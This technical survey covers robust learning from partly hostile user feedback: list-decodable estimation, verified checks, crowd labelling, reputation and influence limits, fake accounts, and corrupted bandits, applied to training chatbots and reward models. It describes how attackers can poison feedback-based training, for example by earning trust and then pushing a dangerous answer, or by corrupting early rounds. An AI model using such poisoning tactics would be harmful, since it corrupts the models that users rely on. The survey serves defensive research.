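"Learning from Untrusted Data" studies two versions of the problem. In list-decodable learning, which Balcan and colleagues introduced in 2008, an algorithm returns at most m answers and guarantees that at least one is within a stated error of the truth. In semi-verified learning, the algorithm returns one answer. It receives n data points, of which an unknown subset of αn points comes from the distribution of interest and the rest are arbitrary, plus k verified points from that distribution.

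Here a user is honest only if their feedback follows the same distribution as the trusted set. The guarantees therefore hold against biases that users share as well as attacks, as long as at least a fraction α of the feedback follows that distribution.

### From a list to an answer, and back

A method that solves either problem can be used to solve the other. Given a list of m candidates, the developer tests each one on the trusted set and keeps the best, which takes on the order of log m verified examples.

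Suppose the candidates are reward models, and the best one predicts trusted preferences correctly 10 percentage points more often than any other. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, about 1,200 trusted comparisons are enough to identify the best of 20 candidates with 95% probability. For 2,000 candidates, about 2,100 are enough, so a hundred times as many candidates require less than twice as many comparisons. The size of the best model's lead matters far more. If it leads by 30 points, about 130 comparisons are enough for 20 candidates.

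In the other direction, a developer with no verified examples can still use a method that needs k of them, by drawing k random items from the untrusted data and treating them as verified. All k are honest with probability α^k, so repeating this about (1/α)^k times gives a good chance that at least one set is entirely honest. With α = 0.1 and k = 3, the repeated runs produce a list of about 1,000 answers. This is impractical, but the argument is useful for proving limits, because any problem that requires very long lists must also require many verified examples.

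### Why the honest cluster can be found

Charikar and colleagues explain their positive results with an intuition about clusters. Dishonest data can shift the answer only slightly if they resemble the honest data. To shift it a lot, they have to look different, and an algorithm can then separate them into their own cluster.

A simple but very slow procedure makes this precise. If there are a million data points and α = 0.1, then 100,000 of them are honest. A group of at least 100,000 points is stable if every subset of 5,000 or more has an average within some distance s of the group's average. The procedure searches for stable groups, accepting a new one only if it shares at most 5,000 points with each group already found. Because the groups overlap so little, the data can contain at most 2/α = 20 of them.

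When the search ends, some group on the list must contain at least 5,000 of the honest points, because otherwise the procedure would have added the honest points as a new group. The average of those shared points is within s of both the honest average and the listed group's average. The honest average and the group's average are therefore at most 2s apart, whatever the attacker did.

The size of s depends on how spread out the honest data are. If their standard deviation is at most σ in every direction, the average of any fraction β of them is within σ/√β of their overall average. The shared points make up at least a fraction α/2 of the honest data, so s is about σ√(2/α), and the final error is of order σ/√α.

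Trying every possible group would take far too long. The efficient algorithm of Charikar and colleagues gives every data point its own estimate of the answer and keeps all the estimates within a small ellipse. It then reduces the weight of any point whose own estimate fits that point much better than an average of many other points' estimates would, and repeats. Given at least d/α data points in d dimensions, it returns on the order of 1/α candidate averages, and one of them is within order σ/√α of the true average, up to a logarithmic factor. If α is at least 0.51, a single candidate is enough.

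This error doesn't grow with d, whereas the average of k trusted examples has a typical error of σ√(d/k). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the list is more accurate than the trusted average when k is less than αd. With 10,000 dimensions and α = 0.1, that means fewer than about 1,000 trusted examples. In one dimension the list is useless, because its error of about 3σ is worse than that of a single trusted example.

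### When each user rates only a few items

The theorem on averages assumes that each data point has a value in every dimension, but real users rate only a few answers out of many thousands. In *A Data Prism*, Meister and Valiant (2017) study this case for yes-or-no ratings. Each reviewer rates r items chosen at random. A fraction α of reviewers are good, meaning each of their ratings is wrong independently with probability at most p. The other reviewers may coordinate in any way. The developer also learns the true values of a few randomly chosen items.

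Meister and Valiant prove that the developer can recover nearly all the true values if

α > 1/(2 − 2p)^r.

If each reviewer gives ten ratings and good reviewers make no mistakes, one good reviewer in 1,024 is enough. The threshold rises to about 1 in 357 if good reviewers are wrong 10% of the time, and to 1 in 29 if they are wrong 30% of the time. With one rating each and no mistakes, the condition becomes α > 1/2, the usual honest-majority requirement.

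The developer considers one set of r items at a time. There are 2^r possible patterns of answers to r yes-or-no questions, so the average share of reviewers per pattern is 1/2^r. The developer rules out every pattern with a share of 1/2^r or less. Good reviewers alone give the true pattern a share of at least α(1 − p)^r, which the condition keeps above 1/2^r, so the true pattern is never ruled out. At least one other pattern is always ruled out, because the patterns can't all have more than the average share.

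Each exclusion is weak, but together they leave only a limited number of substantially different solutions, however many items there are. For example, if the only answers left for every pair of items are "yes, yes" and "no, no", either all the items are "yes" or all are "no", and one verified item shows which. A few errors may remain. If the only exclusion is that no r items can all be "no", up to r − 1 items could still be "no", and a few verified items probably won't reveal them.

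The threshold can't be improved, because when α equals 1/(2 − 2p)^r, the other reviewers can make every pattern equally common, which leaves no information in the data.

The drawback is that the method needs many reviewers, because enough of them must have rated each possible set of r items. With 1,000 items and ten ratings per reviewer, it needs on the order of 10^30 reviewers. With two ratings per reviewer, a million might be enough, up to logarithmic factors, but then more than a quarter of the reviewers must be honest.

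The number of items that must be verified doesn't depend on the total number of items, but it may still be large. The fast version of the algorithm needs a number of verified items proportional to 2^(2r), which is about a million for r = 10 before dividing by the permitted error rate. A slower version needs on the order of (1/ε)(r log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)), where ε is the permitted share of wrong answers and δ is the chance of failure. With r = 10 and both ε and δ set to 5%, that is about 660, up to a constant factor.

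Meister and Valiant also describe a use that involves no attackers. A company has old survey data from all its customers and wants to know what students prefer, but the survey didn't record who was a student. The company could recover students' preferences on nearly all the products by asking a few students about a few of them. Similarly, a developer could use trusted feedback from one group of users to find that group's preferences in anonymous feedback. When each reviewer rates more items, a manager who checks a few items needs far fewer reviewers.

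### More accurate lists

An error of order σ/√α is more than 3σ at α = 0.1, which is too crude for many purposes. If the honest data follow a Gaussian (normal) distribution, later algorithms reduce the error to order σ√log(1/α), or about 1.5σ at the same α. No method can do better with a list whose length is a fixed power of 1/α.

The older proof technique could not have given a much stronger guarantee. It finds a group of points that overlaps with the honest data, but the overlap may not be representative of it. In a normal distribution, for example, the highest tenth of values averages about 1.75σ above the mean. Knowing only that the group contains some tenth of the honest data therefore doesn't rule out an error of that size.

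Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, ask what a longer list could achieve. They assume that honest data follow a Gaussian distribution with an unknown mean and a known spread of 1 in every direction. They prove that a list of length

L = exp(O(log²(1/α)/ε²))

is enough for one candidate to lie within any chosen distance ε of the true mean. The length doesn't depend on the number of dimensions. They also prove that a list of this form is necessary, although the constant in the exponent may differ.

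### Why only so many candidates can coexist

The proof limits how many different means the same data could support. A candidate mean is plausible if the data could include an honest share α drawn from a Gaussian centred on it, meaning that the density of the data is at least α times the density of that Gaussian at every point.

Chen and colleagues begin with candidates that are at least 10√log(1/α) apart. They divide space into regions according to which candidate is nearest. The candidates are far enough apart that at least half of each one's Gaussian lies in its own region, so each region must contain at least α/2 of the data. Because the regions don't overlap, there are at most 2/α candidates, or 20 when α = 0.1.

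The number of candidates is harder to bound when they are closer together, because each one's Gaussian spills into its neighbours' regions. Let q_i be the share of candidate i's Gaussian that stays in its own region. By the same argument, the q_i must sum to at most 1/α. If q_i were only 1/l for each of l candidates, the sum would be 1 however large l was, so the bound would not limit l.

Chen and colleagues show that q_i must be larger than this. They compare each region with a smaller one, whose probability p_i is the chance that a random Gaussian vector points more towards candidate i than towards any other. These probabilities add up to 1. Because the candidates are at least ε apart, the true region contains the smaller one plus a border of width ε/2. A theorem called Gaussian isoperimetry gives the least probability that such a border can add. For ε up to 1, the result is roughly

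q_i ≥ p_i × exp(cε√log(1/p_i)),

where c is a constant. If all the p_i are equal to 1/l, the q_i add up to at least exp(cε√log l). This sum can't exceed 1/α, so log l is at most log²(1/α)/(c²ε²), which gives the length of the list.

The p_i need not be equal, and the argument would fail if a few candidates could have nearly all the probability, as with 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Sudakov's minoration inequality rules this out when there are many well-separated candidates.

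The matching lower bound comes from an attack. The attacker places half of all the data in one Gaussian cloud, which supplies most of the density required for each of many false means. For each false mean, the attacker then adds only a few points far out in that mean's direction. With α = 0.1 and ε = 0.5, this attack produces at least 37 equally plausible means if the data has at least 37 dimensions.

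### How many trusted examples the list saves

To choose from the list, Chen and colleagues hold a tournament. For each pair of candidates that are far enough apart, they project the trusted examples onto the line between the two. The candidate on the same side of the midpoint as the examples' average wins the match. They output any candidate that wins all its matches. Each match uses only one dimension, so its accuracy doesn't depend on d. With about log L/ε² trusted examples, the best candidate is likely to win every match.

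With α = 0.1 and ε = 0.5, log L is about 5.3/0.25 = 21, and the number of trusted examples is about 21/0.25 = 85. Averaging trusted examples alone would take d/ε² of them to reach the same error, which is 40,000 in 10,000 dimensions. Averaging only the 85 would give a typical error of about 11.

The following table gives the same calculation for other target errors, with α = 0.1 and d = 10,000. It sets every unknown constant to one, so only the orders of magnitude are meaningful.

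| Target error ε | Length of list | Trusted examples, with the list | Trusted examples alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 5 | 10,000 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 billion | 85 | 40,000 |
| 0.25 | 7 × 10^36 | 1,400 | 160,000 |
| 0.1 | 10^230 | 53,000 | 1,000,000 |

The constants could change the comparison. In the published proof, the tournament may choose a candidate whose error is eight times that of the best one on the list. To guarantee a final error of 0.5, the best candidate would need an error of 0.0625. The formula would then give about 350,000 trusted examples instead of 85, which is more than the 40,000 needed without the list. A better selection rule would probably reduce the figure a great deal, but the theorem doesn't establish a saving at 10,000 dimensions. The theorem does establish that the number of trusted examples stays the same as d grows. At ten million dimensions, trusted data alone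 would require 40 million examples, so using the list would take fewer even with the factor of eight.

The untrusted data are the bigger problem, because the efficient algorithm needs about d^(log L) + exp(L) untrusted points. At ε = 0.5, with constants set to one, exp(L) has about 700 million digits. Even at ε = 1 it has 88 digits. The algorithm first searches for a smaller subspace that contains all the plausible means, then tries every point on a fine grid inside it. The dimension of this subspace doesn't depend on d, but at α = 0.1 and ε = 0.5 the bound on it is far larger than 10,000, so for data in 10,000 dimensions the first step isn't guaranteed to help. Nobody could run the algorithm at these values, even though its running time is polynomial in d when α and ε are fixed, as Chen and colleagues state.

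### When the spread of honest data is unknown

The theorem of Chen and colleagues also assumes that the developer knows how honest data vary in every direction. Without this knowledge, the number of trusted examples has to grow with the number of dimensions.

Charikar and colleagues prove this with a different attack. Suppose all the data form one round Gaussian cloud. A smaller Gaussian can fit inside it with its mean off-centre, as long as it is slightly narrower in the direction of the shift. If the honest data are this smaller Gaussian, the attacker can hide them by filling in the rest of the cloud. The shift can be in any direction, so the plausible means fill a ball in d dimensions, and a list that covers them to within a fixed distance needs about 2^d entries. The attack fails if the developer knows that honest data have the full width of the cloud, because a shifted Gaussian of full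 width would stick out on one side.

A single accurate answer then requires at least (d − 2)/log₂(1/α) verified examples, by the argument that turns verified examples into lists. With α = 0.1 and d = 10,000, reducing the error below about 0.32σ takes at least 3,000 verified examples, even with unlimited untrusted data. With trusted data alone, it would take about 100,000. Untrusted feedback could therefore still greatly reduce the number of verified examples needed, but not to a few dozen.

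The limit applies only to errors this small. The cruder guarantee of order σ/√α requires much weaker assumptions. The spread must be bounded, but the developer doesn't need to know it, and can choose from the resulting short list with few trusted examples.

### Regression and classification

Training a model usually means learning to predict something from inputs, which is harder than estimating an average. List-decodable algorithms exist for linear regression, where the prediction is a weighted sum of the inputs, but the running time and data they need grow exponentially in 1/α. *Batch List-Decodable Linear Regression via Higher Moments* (2025) notes that statistical-query algorithms, a broad class of methods that use the data only through averages, cannot avoid this growth.

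The problem becomes much easier if data arrive in batches and each batch is either wholly honest or not. *Efficient List-Decodable Regression using Batches* (Das, Jain and colleagues, 2022) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for the case where each honest batch has at least about 1/α examples. The algorithm needs about d/α² honest batches and returns a list of on the order of 1/α² answers. The 2025 paper reduces the required batch size further by using more detailed information about the input distribution. In one version, the batch size grows in proportion to 1/√α instead of 1/α.

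The ratings from one user account form a natural batch. If one account in ten is honest, a developer would want at least ten ratings from each, up to constant and logarithmic factors. This fits the earlier result that adding users can't make up for having too few ratings per user. So a developer who removes account identifiers before training, perhaps for privacy, loses information that can make the problem tractable.

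Classification has weaker guarantees. Charikar and colleagues apply their general method to logistic regression, a standard way to learn yes-or-no predictions, and obtain an error bound of order 1/√α. They call the bound "essentially vacuous" because a model that always predicts 50% has a loss of only 0.69. They also cite proofs that learning a linear boundary between two classes is NP-hard in general when any fraction of the data is corrupt, so an efficient algorithm is unlikely to exist without further assumptions.

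One approach is to assume more about the inputs. *The Power of Iterative Filtering for Supervised Learning with (Heavy) Contamination* (2025) describes a method that filters out suspicious examples, fits a polynomial to the rest, and classifies new examples by the polynomial's sign. For d input features and a polynomial of degree ℓ, its analysis requires on the order of (d + 1)^ℓ/ε² examples, which is about ten billion when d = 10,000, ℓ = 2 and ε = 0.1.

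### What a language model would need

A training step for a language model involves estimating an average. Each piece of feedback implies a change to the model's weights, and the developer wants the average of the changes implied by honest feedback. The number of dimensions is the number of weights. For a model with a billion weights and α = 0.1, the d/α data points of Charikar and colleagues come to ten billion. Even Cursor would take about 25 days to collect that many from its autocomplete model, and much of the feedback would be out of date by then.

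The changes that honest feedback calls for are also unlikely to follow a Gaussian distribution, and the developer doesn't know their spread. The 85 trusted examples are therefore a poor guide to how many a real system would need.

The two-step approach may be more useful than the theorems. A developer could describe each user by a few dozen features of their rating history, group similar users, and train a separate reward model on each group's ratings. The developer would then need the trusted set only to choose among the groups. With 20 groups and a 10-point lead for the best model, this would take about 1,200 trusted comparisons by the earlier calculation, even if each reward model has billions of weights. However, this shortcut has no worst-case guarantee. An attacker who learns which features define the groups can get into the honest users' group by imitating them on those features.

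## Checking a few items to learn which users to trust

Honest users are easier to find when the developer knows which account submitted each rating, because checking one item then tests everyone who rated it. Suppose honest users answer yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time, hostile users answer at random, and half of all accounts are hostile. A user who agrees with the developer on all four of four checked items is then honest with probability 91%, and the chance that this user is right about an unchecked item rises from 70% to about 87%. If 200 people rated each of 1,000 checked items, the developer gets 200,000 such tests from 1,000 checks. The developer can then use passing users' ratings of unchecked items to assess other people who rated those items.

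Comparing users' ratings directly with the checks works poorly when ratings are sparse. With a million items, 1,000 random checks and 100 ratings per user, about 90% of users have rated no checked items. Two users have rated an average of 0.01 items in common, so comparing users with each other seldom helps either.

### Curating a dataset with a fixed number of checks

Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, get around this by using the pattern of all the ratings at once. In their model, N users rate m items of unknown quality between 0 and 1, and a manager, who plays the developer's part, wants to find the best fraction β of the items. A fraction α of the users are reliable, meaning that their ratings match the manager's on average and their errors are independent. The other users may collude and may know exactly how the reliable users behave.

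The method assigns each user random items to rate, then estimates a table with a row for each user and a column for each item, marking the items that each user would place in the top fraction β. Reliable users agree about quality, so their rows should be nearly identical. An optimisation program finds the table that best fits the submitted ratings, subject to two limits. Each row may mark at most βm of the m items, which stops a spammer from gaining influence by giving half the items full marks. The table must also have a small nuclear norm, a measure of complexity that stays low when many rows repeat the same few patterns. This limit lets the program fill in missing ratings.

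The manager rates a random sample of items only after that. Each user's row gets a score based on how highly the manager rated the items marked in it. The manager then averages the αN highest-scoring rows and turns the average into a definite list of items.

When α is below one half, the manager's ratings are essential because attackers can copy the reliable group, as in list-decodable learning. Here they can do it by shuffling the items. At most 1/α groups can be as large as the reliable one, so the manager has only a short list to choose from.

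Steinhardt and colleagues prove that, with 99% probability, the chosen items are on average at most ε worse than the true best ones. If there are as many items as users, this takes about

1/(βε²) checks by the manager and 1/(βα³ε⁴) ratings by each user,

ignoring constants and logarithms. Neither number grows with the number of users. The manager's share is also close to the minimum, since no method can manage with substantially fewer checks when α is no larger than β.

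If the manager wants the best tenth of the items (β = 0.1), accepts a loss of ε = 0.1, and can rely on half of the users (α = 0.5), the manager needs about 1,000 checks, but each user has to supply about 800,000 ratings. At ten seconds per rating, that is more than a year of full-time work for every user. The next table gives the same calculation for other values. Its last column uses a formula that Steinhardt and colleagues hope someone will prove, log(1/α)/(min(α, β)ε²), but again leaves out the logarithmic factor.

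| Reliable share α | Wanted share β | Permitted loss ε | Checks by the manager | Ratings per user, proved | Ratings per user, hoped for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 800,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 100 million | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 250 | 50,000 | 250 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 22 | 2,000 | 22 |

Part of the gap may come from the proof. To restrain attackers, Steinhardt and colleagues loosen the limit on the nuclear norm by a factor of 2/ε, and they don't know whether this is necessary. If it isn't, the requirement in the main example would fall by a factor of about 1/ε², from 800,000 ratings to 8,000. Even the hoped-for 1,000 is far more than most people will give a chatbot. The theorem shows that the developer's own effort can stay small, but the developer would need either paid raters to supply the other half of the data or a much looser target.

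The full theorem allows reliable users to be harsh or lenient, as long as they rank items roughly as the manager does. Even sincere users would be unreliable under this definition if a taste for flattery changed their ranking. If reliable users are noisy and answer yes-or-no questions correctly only three times in five, the same guarantee requires about nine times as many checks and 81 times as many ratings per user.

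Chat products also lack the overlap between raters that the method depends on. Users mostly rate answers from their own conversations, so most answers have a single rater, and checking an answer usually tests only one user. To test more users with each check, a developer would have to show the same answers to many people, for example by occasionally asking users to rate a stored answer to someone else's question (with the permission of the person who asked it).

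### Dropping users who fail a test

A developer training a classifier can use far fewer labels per user if stronger assumptions hold. *Efficient PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Awasthi, Blum and colleagues, 2017) assumes that a fraction α of users are perfect and that the rest may answer in any way. It also assumes that some classifier of the chosen type gets every item right, and that the developer decides who labels what.

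Perfect users always agree with each other, and hostile users make up at most 1 − α of the pool, so any majority larger than 1 − α must include perfect users and must be right. The developer polls a sample of users on each item and accepts the majority's label if the majority exceeds 1 − α/4. Otherwise, the developer asks an expert for the correct label, drops every user who got the item wrong, and starts again with the remaining users.

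Suppose there are 400 perfect users and 600 hostile ones, so α = 0.4 and the required majority is 90%. If all 600 lie about an item, the developer can remove them all after a single expert answer. If 150 lie, the majority is only 85%, so the developer checks the item and removes those 150, which raises the perfect share to 47%. If 50 lie, the developer accepts the majority's label without a check, and the label is correct. The attackers therefore never get a wrong label accepted, and they lose accounts whenever enough of them lie to trigger a check.

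Awasthi and colleagues prove that if a fraction α of users are perfect, at most 2/α expert answers are enough. That is 20 answers when a tenth of users are perfect, and one answer is enough when α is about 0.4. Each user labels on the order of 1/α items, and the number of expert answers doesn't depend on the size of the dataset.

They also reduce the number of labels needed from the crowd. Labelling every training example by majority vote takes more votes per example as the dataset grows, because the developer needs all the labels to be right. Awasthi and colleagues instead train a first classifier on a small, carefully labelled sample. For each new item, the developer asks one user at a time and stops as soon as most answers agree with the classifier. If at least 70% of users always answer correctly, this takes at most 2.5 answers on average for an item that the classifier has right. If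 the answers keep disagreeing with the classifier, it is probably wrong, so the developer collects more labels for that item. The developer then trains a second classifier that gives these mistakes extra weight, and a third on items where the first two disagree. The final label is the majority vote of the three. If each classifier has an error rate of 5% on the kind of items it was trained on, the combined error rate is at most about 0.7%.

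Zeng and Shen (2023), in *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd*, allow reliable users to make mistakes, as long as the chance of a mistake on any item is below α/16. Some reliable users will then fail a test, but the pool still improves if each test removes a larger share of the hostile users. The number of expert answers needed is again on the order of 1/α when mistakes are rare, and it doesn't grow with the dataset.

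At α = 0.4, a reliable user may be wrong at most 2.5% of the time, and this must hold for every item, including the hard ones. Zeng and Shen mention an experiment in which more than 60% of respondents confidently agreed that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (it is Harrisburg). A developer who used that question as a test would drop many honest users. The method also picks test items because users disagree about them, so it will tend to choose questions that honest users find difficult. A safer version for ordinary users would lower a user's weight after a wrong answer instead of dropping the user, although the proofs don't cover it.

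Zeng and Shen also let users compare two items, which people often find easier than labelling one. The number of labels then grows with the logarithm of d/ε rather than in proportion to it, where d measures the complexity of the classifier and ε is the permitted error rate. The total number of questions doesn't fall, because comparisons replace the labels saved. This may suit a developer whose users readily say which of two answers they prefer but seldom give a reliable score.

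Awasthi and colleagues can identify the good users without an expert if a majority of users are good but none are perfect. They assume good users have an error rate of at most ε, while bad users are wrong at least 4ε of the time. Two good users then disagree on at most 2ε of items, while a good user and a bad user disagree on at least 3ε. The developer links pairs of users who disagree on less than 2.5ε of a shared sample, and the largest connected group contains all the good users and no bad ones. With 1,000 users and ε = 5%, each user has to label roughly 200 items, up to a constant factor.

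### Limiting what each dishonest user can cost

Sorting users into good and bad is hard when each interaction provides only weak evidence. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) aims instead to limit the total harm that dishonest users can do while honest users learn whom to trust. Honest users' own experiences take the place of a trusted set.

There are N users and T rounds. In each round, two users get an opportunity to interact, and if they do, each receives a payoff between −ρ and ρ. One of the two can also stand for a resource, such as a film or a restaurant, and interacting then means trying it. The benchmark is what the honest users would have earned if they had known each other from the start and interacted only with each other.

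The protocol keeps a matrix P whose entry P_ab is the probability with which users a and b should interact. Every entry starts at 1, so everyone trusts everyone. After each round, an online learning algorithm (one that updates its choices as results arrive) proposes two further matrices, J for "join" and C for "cut", and each entry of P becomes

(1 − J_ab − C_ab)P_ab + J_ab.

If trust is 0.8, a cut of 0.1 lowers it to 0.72 and a join of 0.1 raises it to 0.82. The algorithm performs nearly as well as the best fixed adjustment that sorts users into groups, raises trust within a group and lowers it towards outsiders. One person's bad experience can therefore reduce trust between people who have never met. Trust never falls to zero, so people who lost it unfairly can regain it.

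The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the honest users did much worse than the benchmark. Then one fixed adjustment, connecting the honest users to each other and cutting them off from everyone else, would have greatly improved their payoffs. But the learning algorithm guarantees that no such adjustment could have helped much, so the honest users can't have done much worse than the benchmark. The proof doesn't depend on which users are honest, so the guarantee holds for every group of users who follow the protocol, including groups with incompatible tastes.

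The honest users' total shortfall, called regret, is at most on the order of

ρ(NT²)^(1/3).

Let q = T/N be the number of rounds per user. The bound is then ρNq^(2/3), so each additional dishonest user increases the total loss to honest users by about ρq^(2/3). With q = 400 and constants set to one, that increase is about 54ρ, compared with about 400ρ if nobody ever reacted to bad experiences. The bound holds however dishonest users behave, even if one cooperates for 300 rounds and then turns hostile.

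Christiano also proves that no protocol can guarantee a regret below the order of ρ√(NT), or 20ρ per dishonest user in the example. In the proof, every payoff is a coin toss, so no strategy earns anything on average. But some group of users will have done well together by chance, and no protocol could have identified that group in advance.

The gap between the two bounds matters in practice. If half the users are honest, reducing their average loss to a tenth of ρ per round takes about 8,000 rounds per user under the proven guarantee, but would take about 400 with a protocol that matched the lower bound. Christiano similarly estimates that better bounds could cut the number of interactions needed per user from tens of thousands to hundreds.

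The protocol assumes that interactions happen one at a time and that everyone learns the result of each before the next begins. If many happen at once, its regret grows at least in proportion to their number. This seriously limits its use for language models, because thousands of people may rate the same version of a model before the developer can update it. The protocol also makes a separate decision for each pair of users, whereas a developer usually trains one model for everybody.

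A later paper, *Collaborative Prediction with Expert Advice* (Christiano, 2016), comes closer to shared learning. It considers many users who face similar prediction problems and want to pool their experience. If all of them are honest and have similar tastes, its algorithm does as well as ordinary pooling. If most are hostile, the results are never much worse than they would have been without the hostile users. This guarantee resembles that of the best-weighted average, which user ratings can't make worse, but it holds against an overwhelming hostile majority and doesn't require the developer to know the corruption rate.

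### Making users earn their influence

Resnick and Sami limit each account's influence directly in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*. A recommender system predicts how a target person will rate an item, and each new rating from someone else changes the prediction. Once the target rates the item, the system can measure whether each change made the prediction better or worse. For example, a user whose rating moved the prediction from 3.0 to 3.5 stars earns credit if the target gives the item 4 stars and loses credit if the target gives it 2.

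The influence limiter restricts how far a user can move the next prediction, so that the worst damage the next rating could do never exceeds the credit the user has earned so far plus a small starting allowance. To limit the total net damage from F fake accounts to c, the developer sets the starting allowance to c/F, because each account can do at most that much more harm than good. A developer with a trusted set could treat its own checkers as the target, so that users gain or lose credit whenever the developer checks an item they have rated.

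This protection loses information from honest newcomers, because the system ignores most of their feedback until they have earned credit. Resnick and Sami prove that the information lost from each honest user is at most on the order of log(F/c), and that any equally robust system must lose about as much in the worst case. An attacker can imitate an uninformed user who guesses at random, and it takes many ratings to tell a well-informed user from a lucky guesser.

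Strong protection doesn't delay frequent raters much, because the number of helpful ratings a newcomer needs grows logarithmically with the number of fake accounts. Suppose each helpful rating doubles a user's allowance. A newcomer who starts at a thousandth of a point needs about 10 helpful ratings to reach a full point, and one who starts at a millionth needs about 20. Protecting against a thousand times as many fake accounts therefore only doubles the wait. But a user who leaves three ratings a year will never have much influence, and most chatbot users probably rate about that rarely. If the number of fake accounts is unlimited, the starting allowance has to be zero, and the system must discard all feedback from honest users.

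The limiter allows less damage per fake account than Christiano's protocol, but it needs repeated evidence about the same rater from the same target. Christiano's protocol still works when people seldom get advice from the same source twice. The limiter also gives users a reason to be honest, since they gain influence by rating accurately. In Christiano's protocol, an otherwise honest user can gain in the short run by understating their payoff.

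### Fake accounts

An attacker who can open accounts freely can undermine all of these methods. If 1,000 honest users face 9,000 fake accounts instead of 1,000, the honest fraction α falls from 0.5 to 0.1. The method of Awasthi and colleagues then needs up to 20 expert answers instead of 4, which is still easily practical. The work that Steinhardt and colleagues' proof requires from each honest user rises 125-fold, although the manager's work hardly changes. Christiano's bound limits the harm per account, but he says explicitly that this isn't enough to deter someone who can create many accounts.

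*Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, 2026) reviews older results that explain why fake accounts are hard to defend against. John Douceur showed that without a central authority to vouch for identities, nobody can prevent attacks that use fake accounts under realistic assumptions. Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved that no symmetric reputation function, meaning one that treats all accounts alike, is proof against fake accounts. An attacker can copy the entire network of honest users, and a symmetric function must give the copies the same scores. Some asymmetric functions do resist fake accounts. A trusted set provides this asymmetry because the developer's checks agree with the real network and not with its copy.

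A company that runs a chatbot can act as a central authority, which a peer-to-peer network lacks, so it can require a phone number or a payment before it counts an account's feedback. Christiano suggests a deposit large enough to cover any harm a newcomer might do, refunded if the interaction goes well. Combining a price per account with an influence limit sets a minimum cost for an attack. If an account costs an attacker $2 and the developer sets F = 100,000, doing damage c costs at least $200,000. Without a price, an influence limit only makes the attacker open more accounts. Prost likewise concludes that limits on activity, and rules that make reputation slower to gain than to lose, work only if identities cost something.

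Attackers can also rent or buy real accounts. Resnick and Sami mention a market where people paid for high ratings on articles on Digg, a site where users voted on news stories. A phone check wouldn't have stopped this, since the voters were real people. The price therefore has to include the cost of renting or buying an established account, which may be much less than the cost of building one.

Prost proposes measuring reputation with several signals and using the lowest as the score. If an account scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, raising the first to 1.0 increases the average slightly but leaves the minimum at 0.3. Under a linear model, Prost proves that either some combination of tricks raises every signal by more than the effort it takes, or the attacker's net gain can't exceed a limit set by how uneven the account's honest scores are. The developer should therefore choose signals that are hard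 to fake together, such as agreement with checked items and agreement with users from very different groups.

In Prost's simulations, networks of fake accounts and groups of colluding users lost rank once they went beyond small-scale manipulation. But the ranking of honest accounts also followed their true quality less closely, because one weak signal could lower the rank of an otherwise good contributor. The simulations used synthetic data, and nobody has built the full system. Recomputing the reputations of 100,000 accounts took 1.0 to 1.6 seconds, so the calculations are at least practical.

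### Users who behave well until trusted

Patient attackers can rate honestly until they have gained trust, then abuse it. The influence limiter defends against this attack because an account can only use up credit that it has earned by improving predictions. The account's overall effect is still no worse than −c/F. However, credit earned on one subject can be used on any other. An attacker could rate a thousand cooking answers correctly and use the credit to promote one dangerous answer about drug doses. To prevent this, the developer would have to give errors about drug doses much more weight or keep separate credit for each subject. Separate credit would make honest users wait longer to gain influence in each subject.

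Resnick and Sami also measure only the immediate effect of a rating on a prediction. An attacker might submit a rating that does no harm by itself but changes how the system interprets later ratings. Resnick and Sami consider this a greater danger in recommender systems than in financial markets, because attackers often know the algorithm and can work out the effect in advance. The proof by Awasthi and colleagues doesn't cover a user who changes after passing the tests, because it assumes that each user always gives the same label to the same item.

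Users find it harder to fake good behaviour when they can't predict which items will be checked, so in Steinhardt and colleagues' method the manager chooses and rates items only after everyone else has finished. If a developer checks a random 1% of items, an account that lies about 300 items escapes detection only 5% of the time. But an attacker with 300 accounts can tell one lie with each, and each account then has a 99% chance of escaping detection.

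If these 300 lies concern 300 different items, each has little effect wherever honest users have also voted. If they all concern the same item, they may decide the result, but a single check of that item exposes every account. Developers should therefore combine random checks with checks on items where votes from unproven accounts would change the outcome. An attacker who learns the threshold for the second kind of check will try to stay just below it. *PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes this pattern in recommender systems as a cat-and-mouse game, in which attackers design new fake ratings around each new defence. Random checks are harder to evade because an attacker who knows about them still can't tell which items developers will check.

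Items with very few ratings are still vulnerable to manipulation. If only fake accounts have voted on an answer, no disagreement will prompt a check, and a random check will probably miss it. The simplest protection is to leave votes on an answer out of training until several users with an established record have rated it.

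## Guarantees when the model is retrained again and again

Most results so far assume that the developer collects feedback and learns from it once. Retraining makes the problem harder because each version of the model determines what users can see and react to. If false ratings teach a model to stop giving a good kind of answer, honest users can't correct the mistake, because they never see that kind of answer again. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, point out that false preferences can distort even data that nobody has tampered with, since they change what the model tries next. Small amounts of corruption can also add up. At Cursor's pace of one cycle every five hours, a company would release 1,752 versions a year, and an attacker could study each one before choosing the next false ratings.

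### Repeated choice and regret

The simplest mathematical version of this situation is the bandit problem. In each of T rounds, a learner picks one of several options and sees a reward between 0 and 1 for that option only. For example, a developer might send each user to one of two versions of a model. Regret is the total reward the learner loses by not picking the best option every time. If users approve of 60% of one version's answers and 50% of the other's, sending a million users to the worse version gives a regret of 100,000.

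The gap, Δ, is the difference in average reward between the best option and another one, here 0.1. Without corruption, good algorithms have a regret proportional to (log T)/Δ, or about 138 in this example, ignoring constants. They keep regret low by rarely trying the worse option. Active arm elimination, for example, tries all the options in turn and permanently drops any whose average reward is clearly below another's. UCB (upper confidence bound) instead adds a bonus to each option's average reward and picks the option with the highest total. The bonus shrinks as that option is tried more often.

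These algorithms are efficient because they base most of their decisions on a few early observations, but this also makes them easy to manipulate. An attacker who corrupts a number of early rounds proportional to log T can make active arm elimination permanently eliminate the best option.

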